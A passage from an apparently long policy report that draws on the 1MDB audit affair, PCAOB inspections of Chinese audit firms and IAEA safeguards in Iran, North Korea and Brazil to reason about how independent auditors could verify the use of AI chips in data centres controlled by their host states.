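Malaysia's markets regulator also fined Deloitte 2.2 million ringgit (roughly $500,000) over its audits of two 1MDB property subsidiaries. Deloitte had disclosed serious doubts in its 2015 and 2016 audit reports, but had failed to tell the regulator immediately, as the law required, about irregularities that could affect repayments to bondholders. Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC reprimands and fines Deloitte RM2.2 million* notes that the penalty for the main breaches was the legal maximum. A fine of this size would do little to deter a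 firm that earned large fees from a government.

#### The cost of letting the owner try again

An owner's power to replace auditors weakens an audit even if every firm is honest. Suppose each firm independently has a 70 per cent chance of finding a violation and refusing to give a clean report. With one firm, a violator has a 30 per cent chance of a clean report. If the owner can dismiss two firms and try a third, the chance of a clean report rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent.

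If 20 per cent of facilities are in violation, as in the earlier examples, the chance that a facility with a clean report is in violation rises from 7 to 14 per cent. This assumes that the firms reach their conclusions independently and that the relying party sees only the last report. A chip supplier that heard about each dismissal directly from the auditor could treat it as a warning.

### The Auditor-General's report on 1MDB

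The Auditor-General, Ambrin Buang, began examining 1MDB in March 2015 on the prime minister's orders. Although he had secure tenure under the constitution and wide legal powers, 1MDB did not hand over its latest management accounts or its statements from foreign banks, according to The Sun's *1MDB Audit Report declassified, several discrepancies revealed*. The Edge Singapore reported that the state auditors could not access the company's computers and servers either.

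Ambrin was due to present the findings to parliament's Public Accounts Committee on 24 February 2016. Instead, officials called Ambrin to a meeting that day at the office of the chief secretary, Malaysia's most senior civil servant. Najib's principal private secretary attended, as did 1MDB's chief executive, Arul Kanda Kandasamy, and officials from the treasury and the Attorney-General's Chambers. After the meeting, according to Coconuts' *Malaysian court acquits Najib, Arul Kandar of 1MDB audit tampering charges*, four items disappeared from the report:

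- references to two 2014 financial statements
- the issue of Islamic medium-term notes, a form of debt
- the secondary buyer of those notes
- the presence at board meetings of Low Taek Jho, the financier whom US prosecutors accuse of organising the theft

The committee received the report on 4 March 2016, classified under the Official Secrets Act. Members could read it but not disclose its contents, and the committee's own report went to parliament without it (SAYS, *The 1MDB Audit Report Has Finally Been Declassified After 2 Years*). Accounts differ on who classified it. Tony Pua, an opposition member of the committee, blamed the National Security Council (The Star, *Final 1MDB audit report classified as official secret*, 2016). Ambrin said he had classified it himself, under an authority Najib granted in 2012 (Malaysiakini, *Auditor-general says he classified final audit report on 1MDB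 under OSA*).

Najib lost the general election in May 2018, and the new government released the report within a week of taking office. The report found that 1MDB's managers had withheld information from the board and made some decisions without the board's approval, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Declassified 1MDB audit report finds flaws in management* (2018).

#### The court cases

Prosecutors charged Najib with abusing his position to have the report changed, and Arul Kanda with helping him. The High Court acquitted both men in March 2023, for reasons set out in Malay Mail's *Najib, Arul Kanda acquitted in 1MDB audit report tampering case* (2023). The judge found no evidence that anyone had forced Ambrin to make the changes, and accepted Ambrin's view that new information from Arul Kanda justified them. The committee already knew about the missing items and had discussed them openly.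 The judge also found no evidence that Najib had ordered the changes to escape liability, only that he worried about political use of the report. The Vibes' *Court of Appeal tosses appeal against Najib, Arul's acquittal* (2023) reports that an appeal failed in September 2023 because prosecutors had missed their filing deadlines. As a result, no higher court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

The acquittal is good evidence that the prime minister did not simply order a frightened auditor to remove true findings, but it does not settle whether an outsider could trust the report. INTOSAI expects auditors to consider the audited organisation's views, though 1MDB could have sent its corrections in writing. A meeting with the prime minister's private secretary on the day the findings were due would worry a reasonable outsider even if every change was correct.

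Najib was convicted in other cases, however. His conviction for corruption at SRC International, a former 1MDB unit, became final in August 2022. In December 2025 the High Court convicted him of abuse of power and money laundering in the main 1MDB trial. It sentenced him to 15 years in prison and fined him 11.39 billion ringgit ($2.82 billion), according to The News' *Malaysia ex-PM Najib convicted of abuse of power in 1MDB trial* (2025). That conviction is still open to appeal. On 2 December 2026 the Court of Appeal gave him another 90 days to file his petition, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Najib peroleh lanjutan 90 hari untuk fail petisyen rayuan kes 1MDB* (2026).

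### China and the inspection of audit firms

A state can also protect a weak audit by keeping out the inspectors who check auditors' work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, inspects the American and foreign firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Its inspectors read a sample of working papers, the files in which auditors record their evidence and reasoning, to see whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion.

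More than 50 foreign jurisdictions accept PCAOB inspections, according to National Law Review's *PCAOB Signs Statement of Protocol*. China did not accept them and, citing sovereignty and state secrets, restricted the transfer of audit papers abroad and barred foreign regulators from gathering evidence on its territory without permission. American investors could therefore buy shares in Chinese state-owned companies whose auditors American inspectors had not been able to check fully.

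Congress responded in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not fully inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. Affected companies also had to disclose how far the Chinese government controlled them. In 2021 the PCAOB listed 35 audit firms in mainland China and 28 in Hong Kong that it could not inspect, and the SEC identified more than 170 companies that used them, according to Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms*.

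On 12 August 2022 five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, Sinopec and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited low trading volumes and the cost of keeping the listings. Two weeks later the PCAOB and the Chinese authorities signed a protocol on inspections. Two state-owned airlines, China Eastern and China Southern, announced in January 2023 that they would leave too.

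#### The first inspections

According to Vedder Price's *PCAOB Issues New HFCA Act Determination Report*, the protocol provides that the PCAOB alone would choose which firms to inspect. It would also see complete working papers and interview audit staff directly. China's securities regulator, however, said that the papers would pass through Chinese officials, who would also take part in the interviews. Audit staff might speak less freely with those officials present.

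The PCAOB's chair said the agreement was only a first step and that the board would have to test it (PCAOB, 2022). That autumn, the board sent 32 staff to Hong Kong to inspect two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PwC in Hong Kong, and in December it concluded that it had full access. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, pointed out that this finding was about access, not the quality of the audits.

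The inspection reports, published in May 2023, found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits examined and in three of the four PwC audits. The rate across all the firms the PCAOB inspected for that year was about 40 per cent. A deficiency of this kind means the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, not necessarily that the company's accounts were false. Eight audits are a very small sample, and inspectors tend to pick risky ones. The PCAOB noted that first inspections in other countries had also produced high rates. Still, these results suggest that investors had been relying on some weak audits that nobody outside China could check.

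The PCAOB reassesses its access every year, so the December 2022 decision did not clear China permanently. Congress has since shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two. The PCAOB had not restored its adverse finding by the end of 2024. As of 2026, Chinese companies can still lose access to American markets under the law if China blocks inspections again.

#### Why China changed its position

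The threat of delisting is the most plausible explanation for China's concession. China had resisted full inspections for more than a decade, then agreed to them 20 months after the law passed. It may also have wanted to reassure foreign investors while its economy was weak. China also had less to lose by agreeing after some of its most sensitive companies left the exchange, because future inspections would no longer cover their audits.

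Those who relied on 1MDB's audits had no comparable leverage. The audit opinions stood until an American court complaint and a change of government exposed what the fund's managers had withheld, and a chip supplier could not count on either event.

Chip supplies could give an export-control office the same kind of leverage that stock exchanges gave Congress. The 2020 law was credible partly because it required a trading ban after a fixed period, which officials could not easily bargain away. A chip licence could similarly expire unless an auditor from outside the host country had completed an inspection. The July 2026 rule for the UAE moved in the other direction. A host could also follow the Chinese state companies' example by keeping foreign chips out of its most sensitive data centre and accepting audits everywhere else.

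### Do state secrets justify the limits?

Governments have legitimate secrets that a foreign auditor could pass to an intelligence service. An oil company's audit files may describe its reserves, and a state-owned data centre may run work for the armed forces.

In the Lima Declaration, INTOSAI accepts that some information should stay out of public reports, but it leaves the decision to the auditors, who should weigh protected interests against the benefits of disclosure. Ambrin's account, in which the auditor classified the report, formally fits this rule. But the prime minister, who was also the minister responsible for the fund, had granted the power to classify, and the secrecy covered the entire report. Even KPMG could not read the findings at first, and it withdrew its opinions once it could. The next government released the report quickly, which suggests that its contents posed little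 danger to national security.

The US-China protocol shows that narrower protection can work. The PCAOB's inspectors saw complete audit papers but could not copy certain details, such as personal data. The first inspections included audits of state-owned companies. China may still have judged inspections of a few companies too risky, which would help explain why those companies left US exchanges.

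A host state could likewise keep part of a data centre closed, provided that the auditor discloses this. Suppose the operator of the 20,000-chip data centre reserves 3,000 chips for the defence ministry and lets no one examine how they are used. The auditor could report on the other 17,000. But the closed section holds more than five times the roughly 570 chips that could trigger the November export rule, so the manufacturer could not treat the report as clearing the whole site. The host might then let an inspector with a security clearance confirm who uses the closed section, without revealing what they use it for.

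Secrecy is a weaker argument for letting the host appoint the auditor. A firm chosen by an outside body can undergo the same security checks as one the host prefers. But the host would probably run those checks, and could use them to reject strict auditors.

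## Who chooses the inspectors and grants access: nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. It must ask a state to accept each inspector it wants to send, and the state may refuse, so a host state can keep out a strict inspector without using a security check. Governments also own many of the plants that the IAEA inspects, so the agency has decades of experience with hosts that are also owners.

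### How the inspections work

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Their agreements follow a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The procedure is the same whether a company or the government owns the plant:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and the design of each plant that handles it.
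2. The state keeps the accounts and regularly reports changes to the IAEA.
3. IAEA inspectors examine the records and take their own measurements.
4. The IAEA works out how much material the accounts cannot explain.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg. It should have 530 kg left. If inspectors find 526 kg, 4 kg are "unaccounted for". The IAEA must also state how accurate its figures are, because a measurement error of 5 kg could explain the whole gap. Chips are easier to account for because they can be counted individually.

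The state does most of the bookkeeping, and the model agreement requires the IAEA to use the state's accounts and avoid duplicating them. But the IAEA must also make independent measurements. When it decides how often to inspect a plant, it considers whether the operator is independent of the officials who keep the national accounts, so a state that runs its own plants can expect more inspections.

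The agreement also caps routine inspections, based on how much uranium a plant holds or processes and on its enrichment, which is the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to below 5 per cent, and weapons use about 90 per cent. For a plant with uranium above 5 per cent, the yearly limit is 30 × √E inspector-days or 450, whichever is higher. E is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. For 440.9 kg at 60 per cent, Iran's last known stock, E is about 159 and the formula gives 378 days, so the limit would be 450, enough for an inspector to be at the plant every day of the year.

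### What the host can refuse

Designation is the procedure by which a state accepts or rejects individual inspectors. It is one of several ways the model agreement gives the host some control.

| Stage | What the state may do | What the IAEA may do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing inspectors | Reject a candidate, or withdraw its acceptance later | Propose someone else, and refer repeated refusals to its Board |
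| Entering the country | Issue the visas, "as quickly as possible" | Ask for prompt visas |
| Announcing a visit | Receive the inspectors' names, usually one day to one week ahead | Make some routine visits without notice |
| Inside the plant | Send an escort, who must not delay the inspectors | Visit agreed points, read records and take measurements |
| Going beyond the agreed points | Withhold its agreement | Request a special inspection, and take a refusal to the Board |

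The state does not have to give a reason for rejecting an inspector. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the IAEA's Director General can take the matter to the Board of Governors, the 35 countries that oversee the agency, for "appropriate action". The model agreement does not specify how many refusals would justify this step.

A host can weaken an inspection by rejecting only a few people. Suppose 12 engineers are available to audit a data centre. Four are specialists who would each find 90 per cent of violations, and the other eight would each find 30 per cent. An engineer chosen at random would find 50 per cent on average, but only 30 per cent if the host had rejected the specialists. If 20 per cent of facilities are in violation, as in the earlier examples, and the engineers report everything they find, the chance of a violation after a clean report rises from 11 to 15 per cent.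 The relying party might not notice, because the host would still accept eight qualified engineers.

During routine inspections, IAEA inspectors may visit only the points agreed with the state for each plant. If the IAEA considers the state's information inadequate, it can request a special inspection of other places. The two sides must then consult at once, but inspectors get the extra access only "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the IAEA's Board can call on it to act without delay. If the IAEA still cannot verify that no material has gone missing, the Board can report the state to the UN Security Council, but even then inspectors cannot force their way in.

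### Iran before the 2025 war

Iran's government runs its nuclear plants through the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran. In February 2021, almost three years after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran cut back the IAEA's access. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the Board from June 2026, describes three losses:

- early notice of new plants, which a rule called modified Code 3.1 requires as soon as a state decides to build
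- visits to a wider range of sites under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that Iran signed in 2003 but never brought into force
- access to workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium

The IAEA considers the rule on early notice legally binding. Iran applied the Additional Protocol only provisionally, so the access granted under it lasted only as long as Iran wanted.

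These cuts broke the IAEA's continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, the unbroken record of their location that inspectors keep through visits, seals and cameras. After a break, inspectors can count what they find, but they have no direct observations of what came or went in the meantime. If Iran reopened the workshops to inspectors now, the IAEA would have to reconstruct more than five years of production, largely from Iran's own records.

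Iran used its veto over inspectors in September 2023. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Rafael Grossi (2023) announced that Iran had removed enrichment specialists who made up about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. He acknowledged that the safeguards agreement "formally permitted" this, but condemned it as disproportionate and unprecedented.

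*IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* (Davenport, 2023) reports that Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, responded that the inspectors had "politically oriented agendas". An inspector could have such an agenda, but Eslami was defending the removal of his organisation's auditors, and the agreement did not require Iran to prove the charge. The Board took no action at its November meeting.

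Inspections continued, so the IAEA could still measure Iran's uranium, but it had lost people who knew the enrichment plants well enough to notice something unusual. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent was then about 128 kg and more than tripled over the next 19 months.

### The attacks and the Cairo agreement

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because, according to the IAEA, Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. The same day, Iran notified the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors visit it.

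The visit did not take place. Israel began attacking Iran on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances, but in practice inspectors needed Iran's permission to return.

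IAEA inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in late August. On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections at all declared facilities, including the bombed ones. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2026) records ten inspections in October and November 2025, all at undamaged facilities.

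The Cairo agreement lasted 72 days. On 20 November the Board asked Grossi for regular reports on Iran's uranium stock and centrifuges, and the same day Iran declared the agreement terminated. Iran still admitted inspectors to some undamaged facilities. By 27 February 2026 they had visited each of these at least once since the attacks, except for an unfinished power station that held no nuclear material.

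The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its inspections for a second time. Between then and the November Board meeting, Iran admitted inspectors only to Bushehr.

### The Board's decisions in 2026

In June 2026 the IAEA Board demanded access to Iran's nuclear sites but did not refer the country to the Security Council, as Ynet's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reports. In September the United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed a referral in draft resolution GOV/2026/60. They argued in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the IAEA's statute had required a referral since the Board found Iran non-compliant in June 2025, and that the Board had waited more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate.

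The Board adopted the resolution on 9 September by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger opposed and 8 members abstaining. One other member did not vote because it was behind on its payments, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). It was the first time in 20 years that the Board had reported Iran to the Security Council. Security Council action is unlikely, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China can veto it.

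The bombed sites were still closed to inspectors when the Board met again after the referral. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access. In a report to the Board on 13 November, he suggested "technical and gradual measures" to allow inspectors to return. At the Board's meeting six days later, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

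### What the IAEA can no longer state

The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's uranium dates from 13 June 2025 and put the stock enriched to up to 60 per cent at 440.9 kg. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the remaining 8 kg from past operating records. Grossi has said that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, though this does not mean it has one.

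Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but by mid-November 2026 they had not done so for 17 months. The IAEA could no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran had, in what form or where. It also could not say whether Iran had stopped enriching or how many centrifuges it owned. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) adds that the agency did not know the exact location of the new Isfahan plant or whether it contained nuclear material.

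Satellite images offer some clues. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran it had seen regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium. But the images could not show what the vehicles carried.

According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the November report concluded that the agency could not rule out diversion of Iran's declared nuclear material. This is different from finding that Iran has diverted any. A compute auditor shut out of a data centre would likewise have to report that it could not clear the site, and readers might easily mistake this for an accusation.

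### Is inspection impracticable under attack?

Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It said that removing the threats would allow more cooperation. In September its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, told the Board that safe access to the bombed facilities was impossible. In November he argued that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)).

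Iran also fears that inspections could help its enemies choose targets. In a statement before the November meeting, it said it had no solid guarantee that attackers would not use the inspectors' information. The United States sits on the Board and would learn some of what inspectors found, and it has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme.

Grossi replied that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on an end to threats. The IAEA was willing to discuss special procedures for the damaged sites and offered to examine the new Isfahan plant's design at an office in Tehran. The Western governments accepted that safety concerns had affected inspections but said that no technical or nuclear safety reason now kept inspectors out.

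Iran's fear of leaks is reasonable, because an attacker would want to know where its enriched uranium is. The IAEA's model agreement requires the agency to protect confidential information, but lets it give the Board specific details when the agency's work requires it. A host state at risk of attack could raise the same objection to an audit that recorded a data centre's layout and power supply.

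The argument is weaker as a reason to refuse all cooperation. If unusual circumstances make longer restrictions on access necessary, the model agreement requires the state and the IAEA to promptly arrange another way for the agency to do its job. It also lets a state keep sensitive design documents on its own premises for inspectors to read. The Cairo agreement was an attempt at such an arrangement, but Iran ended it after a Board resolution, three months before the next attacks.

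Iran's foreign ministry goes further and says that the attacks caused the alleged non-compliance, but the Board found Iran non-compliant the day before the attacks began.

### Separating the war from state control

War and Iranian decisions contributed differently to each loss of access.

| What the IAEA lost | Effect of the 2025 and 2026 attacks | Effect of Iran's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge workshops, from February 2021 | None at first | Iran ended access |
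| Experienced inspectors, September 2023 | None | Iran withdrew its acceptance |
| All inspections, from 13 June 2025 until late August | The IAEA stopped work and withdrew its staff | The July law suspended cooperation |
| Bombed facilities, since June 2025 | Damage and the risk of more strikes | Iran refused visits and reports |
| Undamaged facilities except Bushehr, since 28 February 2026 | The IAEA stopped work when the attacks resumed | Iran has not let inspectors back in |

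The most useful evidence comes from the months before February 2026, when Iran faced the same threats at all its facilities but let inspectors into only the undamaged ones. Rubble and the danger of another strike could explain why it kept inspectors out of the bombed facilities, but not why it did not send the written report on the uranium there that its safeguards agreement required "without delay". Fear of leaks could explain the missing report, but so could a wish to hide something or keep a bargaining position.

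Iran appears to be bargaining over inspections. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran had already linked cooperation to other demands before the war. In 2023, Eslami told Grossi not to expect progress on a deal for extra monitoring until other governments lifted sanctions, Davenport reported. Part of that monitoring was voluntary, so Iran was entitled to ask for something in return. After 2025, it took a similar approach to inspections it was legally bound to accept.

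War also makes a refusal harder to interpret. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 per cent of states are in violation, and that in peacetime 80 per cent of violators and 10 per cent of compliant states refuse an inspection. A state that refuses then has a 67 per cent chance of being in violation. If the threat of attack raises the refusal rate among compliant states to 60 per cent, that chance falls to 25 per cent. A violator can therefore benefit from a real emergency, because it gives compliant states the same excuse to refuse.

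### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea shut inspectors out in peacetime, after their measurements contradicted its declaration. Its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The following month, it declared that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium, a material used in nuclear weapons, in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors visited the plant at Yongbyon and took samples for analysis abroad.

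Chemists can estimate when someone last purified plutonium. Purification removes the element americium, which builds up again as plutonium-241 decays. Half of the plutonium-241 decays in about 14 years, so the share that has decayed after *t* years is 1 − 2^(−t/14), or 5 per cent after one year, 9 per cent after two and 14 per cent after three. Samples from a single operation should give the same date, but those from Yongbyon pointed to operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

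In February 1993 the IAEA requested special inspections of two sites that it suspected of holding waste from the undeclared operations. North Korea refused, saying that they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme. It also accused the agency of acting for the United States, whose satellite images had helped to identify the sites. The accusation had some basis, since the IAEA was relying on intelligence from North Korea's main adversary. But the plutonium samples that contradicted North Korea's declaration came from the agency's own inspections.

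In March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April, which urged it to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect, but the special inspections never took place.

A year later, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors set some aside to measure later. Measuring them could have shown how long the fuel had been in the reactor, and so how much plutonium North Korea might have extracted earlier. The IAEA had proved that the declaration was false, but could no longer work out how much plutonium was missing. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

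### Brazil's Resende plant

Brazil's dispute with the IAEA ended in a compromise. In 2004 a Brazilian state company was preparing to open a uranium enrichment plant at Resende, using centrifuges the navy had developed. Brazil put up screens to hide the machines from inspectors, saying it had to protect its technology from industrial espionage. Some foreign critics suspected Brazil of hiding the origin of the design, and others worried that Iran would demand the same treatment.

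Late that year the two sides agreed that inspectors could see the pipes and valves around the centrifuges but not the centrifuges themselves. They could also measure the uranium that entered and left. The plant opened in 2006.

This worked because enrichment does not use up uranium. To make 1 kg of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, a plant might take in 9 kg of natural uranium and leave 8 kg of depleted uranium. If someone secretly drew off half the product behind the screen, inspectors would see 9 kg go in and only 8.5 kg come out. An operator could defeat this check by feeding in undeclared uranium through a hidden pipe, so inspectors needed to see the pipework.

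A similar compromise could let a data centre hide its software while an auditor counted its chips. Checking the customers would be harder, because comparing the declared jobs with the chips' total capacity would not expose a barred customer whose job the operator had declared under another company's name.

### Who controls access during a dispute

Iran, North Korea and Brazil had accepted inspections in binding agreements, but inspectors still needed the government's permission for each disputed visit. North Korea admitted inspectors until they asked to see evidence that could have revealed how much plutonium it had hidden. Iran vetoed individual inspectors without a public confrontation, and the Board did not stop it.

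A state that owns part of a data centre would face a similar choice. In the earlier example of a $2 billion site, an adverse finding would cost the sovereign fund $400 million. Suppose the fund's government knows that the auditor is about to find a barred customer. If refusing entry carries a 30 per cent chance of the same loss, the expected cost of refusing is $120 million, so the government would do better financially to keep the auditor out. Refusing would have no financial advantage if the chip supplier treated it as seriously as a violation.

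Timing also helped the IAEA in Brazil. The dispute arose before the plant opened, when Brazil wanted to start enriching uranium and needed to settle the inspection arrangements first. At Isfahan, Iran announced a plant that it had already built or was building, and the IAEA had nothing to withhold. A chip supplier has the kind of leverage the IAEA had in Brazil until it ships the chips. After that, it can threaten to stop future deliveries, but the host can keep using the chips it has while the two sides argue about inspectors' access.

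## Inspectorates funded and governed by the states they inspect

The states that the IAEA inspects fund it, choose its Board and approve the appointment of its Director General, and the agency also depends on them for entry to their plants. A host state would have less control over an international inspectorate than over a local audit firm, but it would probably be a member of the inspectorate and perhaps one of its main funders.

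An inspectorate for AI might depend on even fewer countries. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor how countries regulate the most advanced AI and eventually inspect data centres. Only countries that complied with its safeguards could import the best chips. Belfield expects international rules to focus on 5 to 10 companies, so a few governments might host most of the data centres the agency inspects and also provide most of its funding. The agency would also promote AI research, much as the IAEA promotes nuclear technology. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and supervised nuclear technology until Congress broke it up.

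### How the IAEA limits its members' influence

The IAEA's General Conference, in which every member has a vote, sets each country's share of the budget on a scale adapted from the United Nations' scale. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) proposed total contributions of about €439 million for 2026, including €172 million for safeguards. The largest payer, the United States, has a base rate of 25 per cent, or about €110 million. A country with a rate of 0.5 per cent would owe about €2 million and would gain little influence by withholding it. As with the pooled fees in Gujarat, the money goes into a common budget, so no country pays for its own inspections.

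The IAEA's 35-country Board makes most decisions by simple majority, and no member has a veto. A country that sits on the Board while inspectors question its own programme has one vote in 35. The IAEA's statute forbids the Director General and staff from taking instructions from any government. It also forbids governments from trying to influence them.

The staff also reach the technical conclusions. The safeguards department uses declarations, inspection results, news reports and tips from other governments, as Krawec describes. It draws a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. The Board then decides what to do about any violation, and it can ignore an unwelcome finding, though it has no power to change the uranium measurements by vote.

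### Late and withheld payments

Contributions are due within 30 days of the agency's request, but many arrive much later. In September 2023 Grossi told the Board that the IAEA would run out of money within a month. 44 per cent of members were in arrears, owing more than €200 million in total, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. He thanked the US ambassador for letting the agency use some money "in a creative way" to get through the month. Needing such favours from a member makes an inspectorate less independent in practice than it is under its statute.

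In November 2025 the EU (2025) urged members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to pay in full because of a "serious liquidity situation". Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an opinion article, reports that Grossi, the agency's head, warned again in June 2026 that it might be unable to meet its legal obligations. The United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the budget, and both increasingly pay late.

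The only penalty for late payment is that a member loses its vote once it is about two years behind. The largest payer could therefore owe almost €220 million, half a year's budget, and still vote. In a statement on the 2027 budget, EU countries supported increasing the agency's cash reserve to one-twelfth of its regular budget. That would be about €37 million at the 2026 level. If the largest payer stopped paying and everyone else paid on time, a reserve of that size would cover the shortfall for four months.

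When a state withholds money from an inspectorate, inspections can suffer in a country that has nothing to do with the dispute. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical weapons sites and factories, is missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States has not paid. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the organisation may have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

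This does not show that the United States or China has paid late to obtain gentler inspections. As nuclear-weapon states, both open only selected civilian sites to the IAEA anyway, and the United States has for decades paid many international bodies late in the year because of its budget calendar. But an agency that has almost run out of money has to consider how a critical report would affect the countries whose payments could keep it running.

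Donors have more control over voluntary contributions than over mandatory ones. The main Western contributors began limiting the growth of UN agencies' budgets in the 1980s, and the IAEA came to rely more on voluntary money for work that particular governments valued. Pearls and Irritations warns that this can give donors too much influence over the agency's priorities. For example, a donor could pay for extra inspections in a rival country but not in an allied one.

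### Euratom's double inspections

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) both inspect the same nuclear material in the European Union. Euratom dates from a 1957 treaty, and its inspectors work for the European Commission, the EU's executive. Nuclear operators report directly to the Commission rather than through their governments. The Commission also has enforcement powers that the IAEA lacks. If an operator or government refuses entry, the Commission can seek an order from the president of the EU's Court of Justice. It can also punish an operator that breaks the rules, in serious cases by having outsiders run the company for up to four months.

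Euratom is still governed by the countries whose plants it inspects. During the 1960s negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet Union objected that West Germany and its neighbours would in effect be inspecting themselves. Under an agreement signed in 1973, the IAEA uses Euratom's work but must also take independent measurements and reach its own conclusion.

Since 1992 the IAEA and Euratom have shared equipment and divided some routine inspection tasks. This saves money, but a faulty or doctored instrument could now give both inspectorates the same false reading. Double inspection is worth its cost only if the IAEA has some measurements that Euratom has not handled.

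### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

By the 1980s the governments of Argentina and Brazil had each secretly built uranium enrichment plants, and each worried that the other might want a bomb. In 1991 they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Argentine experts inspect Brazilian plants, and Brazilian experts inspect Argentine ones. The two governments share the costs equally and appoint two members each to the commission that runs the agency. The IAEA also inspects the plants and draws its own conclusions.

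Most ABACC inspectors come from their own countries' nuclear organisations, a tie that would disqualify them under accountants' independence rules. But the tie gives them a reason to be thorough, because an Argentine engineer who overlooked a hidden stock of Brazilian uranium would be putting Argentina at risk.

The arrangement could fail if the two governments became too friendly. Each knows that if it inspects the other strictly, it can expect the same in return, and both may want to keep their technology from outsiders. The IAEA's inspections are the main protection against the two governments going easy on each other. Inspectors have not found a diversion of nuclear material in either country since 1991, but that may be because both governments lost interest in nuclear weapons.

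### Urenco, a state-co-owned company under inspection

Urenco is probably the closest nuclear counterpart to a co-owned data centre. It enriches uranium in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and German utilities own the rest.

The company has good reason to guard its centrifuges. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs that later helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons. A dishonest inspector could also steal designs, but if inspectors never entered the centrifuge halls, an operator could rearrange the pipes to make weapons-grade uranium.

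In the early 1980s the countries with centrifuge technology, the IAEA and Euratom agreed on a compromise called limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors measure the uranium that enters and leaves the plant. A few times a year, they can also demand access to a centrifuge hall without warning, and the operator must let them in within two hours. The delay gives staff enough time to cover sensitive equipment, but not enough to undo a major change to the pipework. Inside, they look for altered pipes and can take measurements at agreed points.

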